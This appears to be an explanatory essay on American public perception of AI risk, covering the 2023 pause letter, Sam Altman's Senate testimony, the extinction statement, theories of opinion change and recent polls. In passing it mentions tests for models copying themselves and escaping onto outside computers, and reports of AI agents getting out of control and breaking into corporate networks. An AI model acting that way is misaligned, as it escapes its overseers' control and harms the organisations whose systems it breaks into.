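# Public perception of AI risk and how it responds to hearings and company warnings

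## The question, and the hearings and statements at issue

Public perception of AI risk means what ordinary people believe about the harm artificial intelligence could do, how much it worries them, and what they want governments and companies to do about it. Pollsters asked few questions about this before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and many afterwards. In the same period, the people who build the technology began to warn Congress and the press about it, which industries seldom do.

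It is hard to tell whether company warnings (public statements of danger from an AI company, its executives, or its current or departing staff) change what the public thinks. The usual evidence is a poll taken in the following days that finds a majority worried, but just as many people may have been worried the week before.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) on 30 May with a warning about human extinction. The release described "growing public sentiment" and cited a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity's future. According to The Hill (2023), Ipsos questioned 4,415 adults between 9 and 15 May, finishing the day before Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the Senate. Reuters published the result the day after he testified, in a story, carried by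 GDN Online, that set the figure beside his testimony. A reader could easily have taken the 61 per cent for a reaction to the hearing, although polling had already ended. Nor can one poll show that a sentiment is growing, since that takes at least two readings of the same question. The figure also doesn't show whether respondents had in mind an open letter from seven weeks earlier, a film or a talk with a colleague.

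### Five things that surveys measure

Surveys about AI measure at least five separate things, which news reports tend to group together as "fear" or "concern". The table's questions are illustrations in the style pollsters commonly use.

| Measure | What it records | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | How worried a person says they are about an outcome | "How worried are you, if at all, that AI could end human life?" |
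| Perceived likelihood | How probable the person thinks the outcome is | "What is the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that AI ends human life this century?" |
| Salience | How much the issue weighs with the person unprompted, or against other issues | "What is the most important problem facing the country today?" |
| Trust | How far the person relies on someone to be honest or act responsibly | "How much do you trust AI companies to put safety ahead of profit?" |
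| Policy support | Whether the person backs a particular measure | "Should companies need a government licence to release the most powerful AI models?" |

Suppose a woman who puts the chance of AI ending human life at 5 per cent sees a clip of an executive warning senators. He gives no number, so she has no reason to revise hers, but she had hardly thought about the matter before and now she does. Her concern has risen, while her perceived likelihood has stayed the same. Her brother, who had never heard of the idea, moves from zero to 5 per cent but isn't concerned, because the danger seems far off and he supposes somebody will deal with it.

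Salience is also different, because issues compete for it. If a pollster lets people name only one most important problem, the share naming AI could stay near zero even if everyone became more worried about it, as long as they all worried more about prices. The share can also rise with no change in concern about AI if people become less concerned about another issue.

Average trust in a company can stay the same even when many people change their minds about it. Some people hear an executive's warning as candour, while others hear a sales pitch or an attempt to shape the rules in the company's favour. If 20 per cent of the public come to trust the company more and 20 per cent come to trust it less by the same amount, the average does not change. Support for a policy has less room to grow when it is already high, since a warning about a rule that 80 per cent of people favour can win over only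 the remaining 20 per cent. Support can also rise without any new fear, for instance when someone who opposed regulation to protect the industry learns that the industry is asking for it.

These distinctions matter for the events that follow, because the speakers and signatories did not all say the same kind of thing.

### The pause letter of March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. It is dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most advanced model. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while ordinary AI development continued. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs could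 not agree on one quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the six months to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The letter also demanded new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research, though the call for a pause tended to overshadow these demands in the news. The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, automate away even fulfilling jobs, develop minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. These concerns were broad enough that someone worried about work and someone worried about extinction could both have signed.

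Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, signed the open letter on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. The Future of Life Institute advertised his signature in its newsletter, along with those of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

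The letter was a warning to the companies, and few of its best-known signatories worked for them. It did, however, cite OpenAI's own statement that independent review before training new systems might become important "at some point", and add, "That point is now".

### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Eight weeks later Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the industry. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written, spoken by a software clone of his voice.

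The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Altman's testimony in it is milder than its reputation. He told the senators that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released so far "vastly outweigh the risks" and that he expected better jobs in the future. He also said that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models", and suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold.

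When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a set scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards built on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent audits, so that neither the company nor the agency would be the only judge of compliance. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, and not for the models of 2023. Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reprints his written testimony, which refers more loosely to "licensing or registration requirements", with incentives for companies that comply.

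The other witnesses did not all agree. Marcus favoured a review before release, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medicines. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her, she said she did not think a new agency was needed, according to Digital Watch's transcript. In her written testimony, she also rejected the six-month pause.

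Altman made the remarks that people remember only after Marcus pointed out that he had not answered a question fully. Blumenthal had quoted Altman's earlier line that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus later said that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said that his worst fears were of the industry causing "significant harm to the world", and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He named no mechanism and gave no probability, so listeners would have learned very little about how likely a catastrophe was. They did get a plain answer on whether the head of OpenAI was uneasy and whether he accepted regulation. If the hearing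 moved opinion, it more likely affected concern, trust and policy support than the perceived likelihood of catastrophe.

Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall a time when large corporations had come before the committee to "plead with us to regulate them".

### The extinction statement of 30 May 2023

Two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center said it kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice worries about the most severe risks, and because experts who shared those worries did not know how many others did.

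The statement made news because of who signed it. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of three leading AI companies, all signed a warning that used the word "extinction". Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, were listed first among the scientists. Other signatories included a serving congressman, several professors at Chinese universities, Bill Gates and Microsoft's chief technology officer. The Center for AI Safety's press release pointed out that no leader of Meta had signed. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers.

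The sentence doesn't estimate how likely extinction is, explain how it would happen or propose a policy. It is a claim about priority, so strictly it bears on salience, meaning how high the subject should rank among the world's concerns. The center's own headline went further and put the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with nuclear war", a comparison of size that the signatories had not quite made. Readers who saw only the headline could reasonably have changed their view of how likely extinction is, a question the signed text leaves open.

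### The Senate Commerce hearing of 8 May 2025

Altman's next prominent Senate hearing had a different purpose, reflected in its title, "Winning the AI Race". He testified with Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. Much of the questioning concerned electricity, building permits, chip exports and China. Senator Tim Sheehy mentioned Terminator and Skynet, the killer machines of the film series, but only to joke that he slept better knowing who was in charge.

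The chairman, Ted Cruz, asked Altman how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" for AI. "I think that would be disastrous", Altman replied. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, the record of the session on Tech Policy Press, noted that this was a change from two years before, when Altman had embraced regulation.

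How large a change it was is open to argument. A licence that a company must hold before it releases a model is a form of prior approval, and Altman had asked for exactly that in 2023. On the other hand Cruz had loaded his question, and the 2023 licence was meant only for models above a high threshold. Later in the session Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, "some policy is good", and added that as he had learned more about how the world works he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". He also told Senator Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach to regulation made sense to him. My reading would be

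 different from yours, two people who had watched both hearings might fairly tell each other: one would see a reversal, the other a man refusing a caricature of his own proposal.

The 2025 session shows that testimony from an AI executive is not always a warning. If it affected public opinion at all, it could as easily have lowered concern as raised it, or lowered trust among people who remembered 2023.

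### How a hearing reaches the public

The May 2023 hearing began at ten on a Tuesday morning and lasted almost three hours, so few people with jobs can have watched all of it. Smith partly acknowledged this in 2025, when he spoke of people who might "watch or read about this hearing" if they took the time. Nearly everyone encounters a hearing as a headline, a few quoted lines or a clip on a phone, and reporters and editors choose the lines.

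News outlets made fairly consistent choices in covering the 2023 hearing. Tech Brew's *OpenAI CEO to Congress* (2023) summarized it as "Regulate me". Below the headline, it quoted Altman's remark that GPT-4 would "entirely automate away" certain jobs, but left out the second half of his sentence, in which he said it would create new and much better ones. O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*, an Associated Press story that Fortune carried, is time-stamped 9:57 a.m., three minutes before the hearing was due to start, so its first version was probably based on remarks released in advance. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023) quoted the "worst fear" line near the top and grouped the two companies in its headline, although they disagreed about whether a new agency was needed.

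"The effect of a hearing" has to mean the effect of its coverage. Editors can ignore a frightening session, which will then change few minds, or widely report a single sentence from a dull one. People also see that coverage alongside other news. On the day Altman testified, Elon Musk told CNBC there was a chance that AI "goes wrong and destroys humanity", a blunter claim than anything in Altman's opening statement, and The Hill included it in its report of the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Someone who answered a survey later that week might have seen Altman's words, Musk's, the poll result, or none of them.

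## Why a hearing or a warning might change opinion

Most people learn about a hearing through the news, so theories of how it might change opinion start with how news affects its audience. In the autumn of 1968, the journalism professors McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet settled on a presidential candidate. They asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they sorted the political news in the nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political information. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* reported that voters more often named the issues that received more prominent coverage, with a correlation of 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

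Agenda-setting is McCombs and Shaw's term for the influence of news coverage on which issues voters consider important. They quoted a remark that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". In 18 of 24 comparisons, the priorities of voters who leaned towards one candidate matched the news about all the candidates better than the news about their own, so these voters did not simply notice the news that suited them.

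A correlation like this could also arise if editors were following the public. McCombs and Shaw replied that none of the nine outlets originated in Chapel Hill, so its voters could hardly have set the agenda for them. But the Vietnam War could have worried both editors in New York and voters in North Carolina without either group influencing the other. McCombs and Shaw accepted that their correlations did not prove that the media set the agenda for voters.

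If McCombs and Shaw were right, heavy coverage of a hearing should make AI seem more important to the public. It would not necessarily make people more worried, since McCombs and Shaw expected the media to have little influence on the direction or intensity of attitudes.

Coverage also affects which part of an issue people think about, an effect researchers call framing. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) described how agenda-setting research moved towards framing, shifting from the prominence of issues to the prominence of their attributes. Reporters could cover the Senate hearing of May 2023 as a story about jobs, a licensing agency or catastrophe. A reader whose newspaper led on the agency might become more favourable to regulation but no more afraid, while a reader who saw only the "worst fears" clip might become more afraid but no more favourable to regulation. A pollster who asked only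 about fear, or only about regulation, could easily miss the effect.

### Hearing a message and accepting it

*The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (Zaller, 1992) gives the best-known account of opinion change. People first have to receive a message, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then they accept or reject it. A person can therefore know all about a hearing and still disagree with everyone who spoke at it. Most political messages start with elites, the political science term for politicians, experts, executives and others with a public platform. An elite cue is a signal from one of these people that others use to form an opinion.

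People who are more likely to hear a message tend to be less likely to accept it. Those who follow politics closely hear most messages, but they also know enough to notice when one conflicts with their views, and they resist it. Those who pay little attention would resist less, but they seldom hear the message. A modest amount of news should therefore, in principle, have the most effect on people who pay moderate attention.

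A simple calculation shows how much this limits the effect of one event. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 40 per cent of adults are already concerned about AI, that 25 per cent hear about a hearing, and that the hearing persuades 10 per cent of the unconcerned people who hear about it. The rise in concern is the share who hear, times the share not yet concerned, times the share of those who change their minds:

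0.25 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

An ordinary poll of 1,000 people could not reliably detect a change that small. If 69 per cent heard about it and nothing else changed, the rise would be about 4 points (0.69 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.041). One news story can therefore change opinion far more than another because more people hear about it, even if it is no more convincing.

The calculation also leaves out people who become less concerned. If 5 per cent of the already concerned people who hear about the hearing decide that the senators have the matter under control and stop worrying, concern falls by 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.05, or half a point, and the net rise is only 1 point. The calculation also assumes that concerned and unconcerned people are equally likely to hear the news. People who already worry about AI are probably more likely to read about it, so fewer of those who hear the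 news can be newly persuaded.

A presidential speech gives some idea of how large an effect can get. In the late summer of 1971 Richard Nixon announced wage and price controls on television, reversing his own policy, and commentators on all sides welcomed the change. A survey of political activists happened to be under way. *The mainstream and polarization effects*, a chapter of the same book (Zaller 1992), reports that support for controls among Republican activists jumped from 37 to 82 per cent almost overnight. Democratic activists, who mostly favoured controls already, barely moved. Gallup's polls of the whole public showed a rise of about 10 points in the following weeks. A company executive before a Senate subcommittee should move opinion a good deal less, because Nixon was a popular president announcing a decision on national television with hardly any opposition, and the executive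 has no party whose supporters are used to following him.

Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the model to cases where elites disagree and send opposing streams of messages. People tend to accept the stream that fits their political leanings. For example, two parties might be equal in size, with the same 40 per cent concerned and the same 25 per cent hearing the news. If one party's leaders endorse the warning and the other's dismiss it, the warning might persuade 20 per cent of the unconcerned listeners in the first party and nobody in the second. Concern then rises by 3 points in the first party and stays the same in the second. The national average still rises by 1.5 points, as before, so publishing only the average would hide the split.

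Poll results can change without people changing their minds. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that most people do not have ready-made opinions. They answer from a mixture of considerations, and those that came to mind recently have more influence. For example, a man may have read that AI might escape human control and also like the way it helps his daughter with algebra. In the week of a hearing, he thinks of the risk and tells the interviewer he is worried. Three months later, when he has just finished the homework with her, he says he isn't, although he has held both thoughts all along.

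In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) later held that the core of his model was sound but that he had overstated the importance of the opinions it explains. He cited Gabriel Lenz, who found that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. Zaller also noted that politicians choose their cues partly by guessing what the public already wants. If senators called a hearing on AI because they sensed that voters were uneasy, rising concern after the hearing could be the same unease that prompted it.

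### Who gives the warning

People also judge a message by who delivers it. According to *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), people may well find a message from an independent scientist or a group of Nobel laureates credible, but may find a nuclear industry press release much less so unless something else in it makes up for doubts about the source. On that basis, a warning from Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio should be more persuasive than one from a chief executive.

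This is hard to apply to AI companies because industry press releases are usually reassuring, while warnings are alarming. Courts have long made allowance for statements against the speaker's interest, on the reasoning that people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. By the same logic, an executive who says his own product could do terrible harm should be more believable than a critic who says so.

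How much a warning changes opinion depends on whether the listener thinks it harms the company's interests. Suppose a woman puts the chance that AI is seriously dangerous at 10 per cent. She thinks an executive would warn of the danger 80 per cent of the time if it were real, but only 10 per cent of the time if it were not, since warnings invite regulation. Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, she should now put the danger at 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47 per cent. Her neighbour also starts at 10 per cent and agrees that executives would warn of a real danger 80 per cent of the time. But he thinks they would do so 60 per cent of the time even if there were no danger, because warnings make the product sound powerful and could lead to licences that keep out smaller rivals. He should move only to about 13 per cent. Few people do this calculation,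 but many ask what the speaker stands to gain.

Listeners may also learn little from an outsider's warning, even if no one doubts his honesty. If a professor has criticised the industry for years, they already expect him to criticise it again.

Resignations are different because the person leaving gives up a job. Kasperson and colleagues listed the resignation of regulators or corporate officials "in conscience" among the events most likely to alarm the public. They thought people would conclude that the managers are concealing the risks and cannot be trusted. That conclusion is more about the company than the technology, so a resignation could lower trust in AI companies more than it raised the perceived likelihood of any particular disaster.

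### Dread, and what happens to a message on the way

Some dangers alarm people out of proportion to the number of deaths they cause. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviews research in which people rated many hazards on many qualities, and the ratings fell largely along two dimensions. One is dread, which is high when people feel they have no control over a hazard and that it could kill many people at once. The other is how unknown the hazard is: whether it is new, whether people can see the harm happening, and whether scientists understand it. Extinction caused by AI would presumably score high on both, as nuclear power did.

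In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reanalysed ratings that Slovic and two colleagues had collected. They found that ratings of risk rose and fell with the expected number of deaths, but ratings of dread did not. This is a further reason to expect a warning to raise people's concern more than their estimates of how likely harm is. Gregory and Mendelsohn also found that risk ratings depended on the benefits people saw for themselves, so regular chatbot users may react differently to the same warning than people who have never tried one.

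Kasperson and colleagues tried to explain why small events can frighten large numbers of people while serious dangers attract little concern. Scientists, journalists, campaigners, public agencies and friends all pass on information about a risk, emphasizing some parts and leaving out others. The radiation released in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power across the world. Indoor radon and driving without a seat belt aroused little interest, although both are serious and well-documented dangers.

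They named four features of information that can make a risk seem larger to the public: its volume, how much it is disputed, how dramatic it is and the images it calls up. Heavy coverage can have this effect even when it is balanced, and they doubted that reassurance could cancel out a frightening claim. They quoted the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who said it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. They also thought that people tend to believe a statement more when several sources repeat it, and that a prestigious source can, at least for a while, make up for a message with little content. The extinction statement of May 2023, a single sentence signed by prominent AI researchers and executives, closely fits this last description.

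Alarm can also spread from one company to its competitors. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, rival French producers were pleased until worldwide sales of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than a quarter. Similarly, the public may apply an AI company's warning about its own models to every AI company, or apply other companies' warnings to that one.

Conversation can add to the effect of a hearing or warning. Jagiello and Hills (2018) described an earlier experiment in which people passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and the perceived risk grew as the message changed. A voter who hears about a hearing secondhand may get a more alarming account than any witness gave.

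Kasperson and colleagues called their framework "fledgling", and it is difficult to refute because it can explain a rise in concern as society amplifying the risk and the lack of a rise as society attenuating it. *Social amplification of risk*, a later study, partly tested the framework on 128 hazard events. It concluded that social processes substantially shape the effects of such events, but in ways that vary systematically with the nature of the risk, so publicity alone cannot turn every hazard into a panic.

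### How long the effect lasts

In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that public attention seldom stays on a domestic problem for long, even when nobody has solved it. Experts may be alarmed about a problem before the public notices it. A dramatic event then brings sudden public alarm and optimism that the country can fix the problem quickly. People gradually learn what a solution would cost them, and they become discouraged or bored, or find the subject too threatening to think about. By then another issue has usually drawn their attention. Interest in the old one falls but stays above where it began, partly because government has set up agencies and programmes to deal with it.

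Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle. A problem is most likely to do so when most people don't suffer from it, when its causes also benefit many people or a powerful few, and when the subject is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. AI now fits the first two conditions fairly well. The third is doubtful, since companies release new models every few months and some of them astonish people, which gives journalists a reason to return to the subject.

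Agreement may shorten the cycle of news attention. The political scientist Danny Hayes observed in *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (The Monkey Cage, 2012) that news organisations struggle to build a compelling story around consensus. In May 2023 a company asked for regulation and senators from both parties were broadly sympathetic. This made a striking headline but gave reporters no conflict to cover the next week.

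*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea against 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which US federal organisations began, ended or gave way to successors. Activity in most policy areas had a clear peak decade. In the five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. This is better evidence about government than about the public, since an agency with a budget can continue after the worry that led to its creation has faded.

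### Predictions the evidence can test

These theories overlap, and several of them could be true at once, but they disagree on points that polls and experiments can check.

- **Concern or only salience.** If coverage does no more than set the agenda, a hearing should raise the share of people who call AI an important issue and leave their level of worry alone. If dread and amplification are at work, worry should rise too, perhaps with no change in how likely people think a catastrophe is. Only surveys that ask about these separately can tell.
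- **Party differences.** While leaders of both parties sound alike, their supporters should move together. Once the leaders split, a gap should open, and it should be widest among people who follow politics closely.
- **Fading.** If a hearing merely brings worries to mind, most of any rise should disappear within weeks or months. If Weinberg was right that scares are hard to undo, much of it should remain. Downs would expect a fall that stops short of the starting point. To distinguish these, a pollster needs a reading before the event, another soon after it and at least one more months later.
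- **Company or outsider.** Doubts about impartiality should make a company's warning weaker than an independent scientist's. A warning that seems to cost the company something should be stronger, unless listeners suspect a sales pitch. The cleanest test is a survey experiment that attributes the same words to different speakers.

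## What people say they fear from AI: evidence from single surveys

A warning about AI can strengthen a fear people already have or introduce a new one, so it helps to know what they feared beforehand. In most American surveys, job loss ranks at or near the top of people's fears about AI, and human extinction, the subject of the May 2023 statement, ranks near the bottom.

### Which harms worry the most people

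The AI company Anthropic (2026) commissioned one of the largest surveys of opinion on AI. Between 1 November and 11 December 2025, the pollster YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally, then rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried".

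In a survey charted in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*, 64 per cent of respondents feared job loss, the most common worry. Cognitive dependency, meaning that people lean on AI until they can no longer think for themselves, came second at 56 per cent, and misinformation third at 52 per cent. None of the other 17 harms worried a majority, and a rogue AI came last at 27 per cent. Anthropic pointed out that the most common fears all had precedents, since automation had already taken jobs, smartphones had created dependency and social media had spread falsehoods.

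Anthropic drew up the list and chose which results to publish, and as a company that sells AI, it has a stake in what the public appears to fear. The results don't obviously serve its interests, though. Anthropic's chief executive signed the extinction statement, yet the harm closest to that statement came last, and the company also published the finding that only 15 per cent of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology. A bigger problem is that the survey counts people who are slightly worried about job loss the same as people who are very worried, so the 64 per cent figure measures how common the worry is, not how strong it is.

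*What concerns people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the research site Clearer Thinking, measured how strongly people felt about each concern. In October 2025, 403 people in the United States rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Ranked by average score, misinformation came first, scams and manipulation second, authoritarian control third and job loss fourth. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people and gains the power to shape civilisation, came 13th. The suffering of AI systems came last.

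The averages were close together, so thirteenth place does not imply indifference. Every concern except AI suffering scored above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), and with so few respondents, the order of many neighbouring items could be due to chance. Only the top three scored clearly higher than the bottom 12.

ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October 2026, using a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling. According to ABC's account, carried by The Pulse of NH as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, the share who saw a high risk was 73 per cent for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent for AI eliminating many jobs, 62 per cent for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54 per cent for greater economic inequality and 33 per cent for extinction.

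| Survey | Sample | What it counted | Top of the list | Extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travis M. | 403 people, October 2025 | Average concern, 0 to 4, across 16 items | Misinformation | Superintelligence, 13th of 16 |
| Anthropic | 51,993 people, November to December 2025 | Share at least "somewhat worried", 20 items | Job loss, 64% | Rogue AI, last at 27% |
| The Pulse of NH | 2,545 adults, October 2026 | Share calling the risk "high" | Hacking, 73% | Human extinction, lowest at 33% |

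A "high risk" could mean a probable harm or a severe one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines risk by both an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) adapts that definition. Hardly anyone disputes that extinction would be severe, so some of the 33 per cent may have called it a high risk for that reason while thinking it improbable.

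Dread alone cannot explain these rankings, since far more people worry about misinformation than about extinction. Either they think extinction is too unlikely to worry about, or they have never pictured it clearly enough to fear it.

Recent news may also affect which risks people name. Hacking topped the ABC list in the same month that Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* described reports of AI agents getting out of control and breaking into corporate networks. If McCombs and Shaw were right about agenda-setting, such reports would have brought hacking to mind when Ipsos ran its survey.

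Surveys that ask people to rank fears from a list miss any fear the list omits. Travis M. acknowledged that his list left out the effects of data centres on local communities and the environment, which had become more prominent during the study. In September 2026, about two-thirds of Democrats, half of independents and four in ten Republicans told the Associated Press that they were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. A survey that asks only about job loss, misinformation and rogue machines might miss the main worry of this large group.

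### Worse for the country than for oneself

People usually expect AI to harm others more than themselves. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin-Madison between 7 and 16 October 2025. When rating how risky AI would be on a five-point scale, 48.6 per cent chose one of the top two points for society, 34.7 per cent for "the average American" and 24.1 per cent for themselves.

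Travis M. found the same pattern by comparing each person's own answers. Some 43 per cent were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4 per cent were more concerned about themselves. Answers about work show a similar gap. In March 2026, 70 per cent of the 1,397 adults in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 per cent of those in work were very or somewhat concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. Worry is more common when people consider their whole household. *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) takes its headline finding from a Reuters/Ipsos poll that June.

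Some of this makes sense, since a woman who never falls for a fake video is still affected if her neighbours do and vote on it. The gap between the risk people see for themselves and the risk they see for the average American is harder to justify, because everyone's individual risks must average out to the average American's. Most people could still be right to feel safer than average if the harm will fall very heavily on a few occupations. Otherwise, many of them are probably underrating their own exposure or overrating other people's.

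Worry about cognitive dependency on AI can be only loosely related to how much people rely on it. Anthropic asked respondents how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a fifth of the 56 per cent who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of the 44 per cent who did not worry. These groups made up roughly 11 and 15 per cent of all respondents, so more than half of those who expected significant disruption were not worried about dependency.

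### Believing in extinction without making it a priority

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27 per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues, and 25 per cent of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

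Subtracting the 25 per cent from the 27 per cent leaves about 2 per cent of the sample, or some 60 people, who both expect extinction and treat AI as a leading issue. That is about a third of the 6 per cent who prioritise AI, not far from the 27 per cent of all voters who expect extinction. Because of rounding, the true share could be as low as a sixth or as high as a half. Still, most of the voters who care most about AI as a political issue seem to be concerned about something other than extinction, perhaps jobs or data centres.

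"Don't care" in the headline is too strong, since voters could name only two issues. Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thought the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compared this to abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to it was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, worried that only a crisis would make AI salient.

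One more mundane explanation is that the question, as Jain reported it, has no time limit, and someone who expects extinction centuries from now has little reason to vote on it this year. Others may not know which party to vote for. In the ABC poll, 49 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI, and a voter who trusts neither party on an issue gains little by ranking it first.

The gap means that a company warning could convince more voters that extinction is likely without making many more of them rank AI as a top issue. If a warning persuaded another 10 per cent of voters, and they ranked issues as existing believers do, about one in 14 of them would put AI in their top two, and the overall 6 per cent would rise by less than a percentage point.

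### Who worries more

Women worry more than men in most of these surveys. In Quinnipiac's March poll 44 per cent of women and 32 per cent of men were very concerned about AI, and Eom and colleagues found that 51 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men rated it highly risky for society. Travis M. also found slightly more concern among women, and among people who called themselves spiritual. But the 12 traits he tested, including age, income, education and politics, together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in people's overall concern.

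His respondents differed more in how much they worried in general than in what they worried about. People who scored high on one concern tended to score high on the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation across the 16 items. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults that September, similarly found that those who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about everything else to do with it. A warning about one danger might therefore mostly affect people who are already anxious about the others.

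Party matters on some questions and hardly at all on others.

| Question | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is highly risky for society (Eom and colleagues, October 2025) | 49% | 50% | 47% |
| Very concerned about AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) | 49% | 42% | 28% |
| High risk of more economic inequality (The Pulse of NH, October 2026) | 66% | 57% | 36% |
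| High risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, October 2026) | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Democrats and Republicans disagree about inequality whatever its cause, so their 30-point gap on that fear probably reflects views of inequality as much as views of AI. Travis M. found the same thing on a smaller scale: conservatives were less concerned than progressives about inequality and discrimination, but the two groups did not differ on the other 14 items. Job loss was the leading fear in Anthropic's survey for both Democrats (67 per cent) and Republicans (62 per cent).

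Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, taken between 13 and 15 September, by 2024 vote. On both the left and the right, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 26 per cent on the left and 17 per cent on the right chose the next level down, a significant risk. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2026, a gap that was absent three years earlier.

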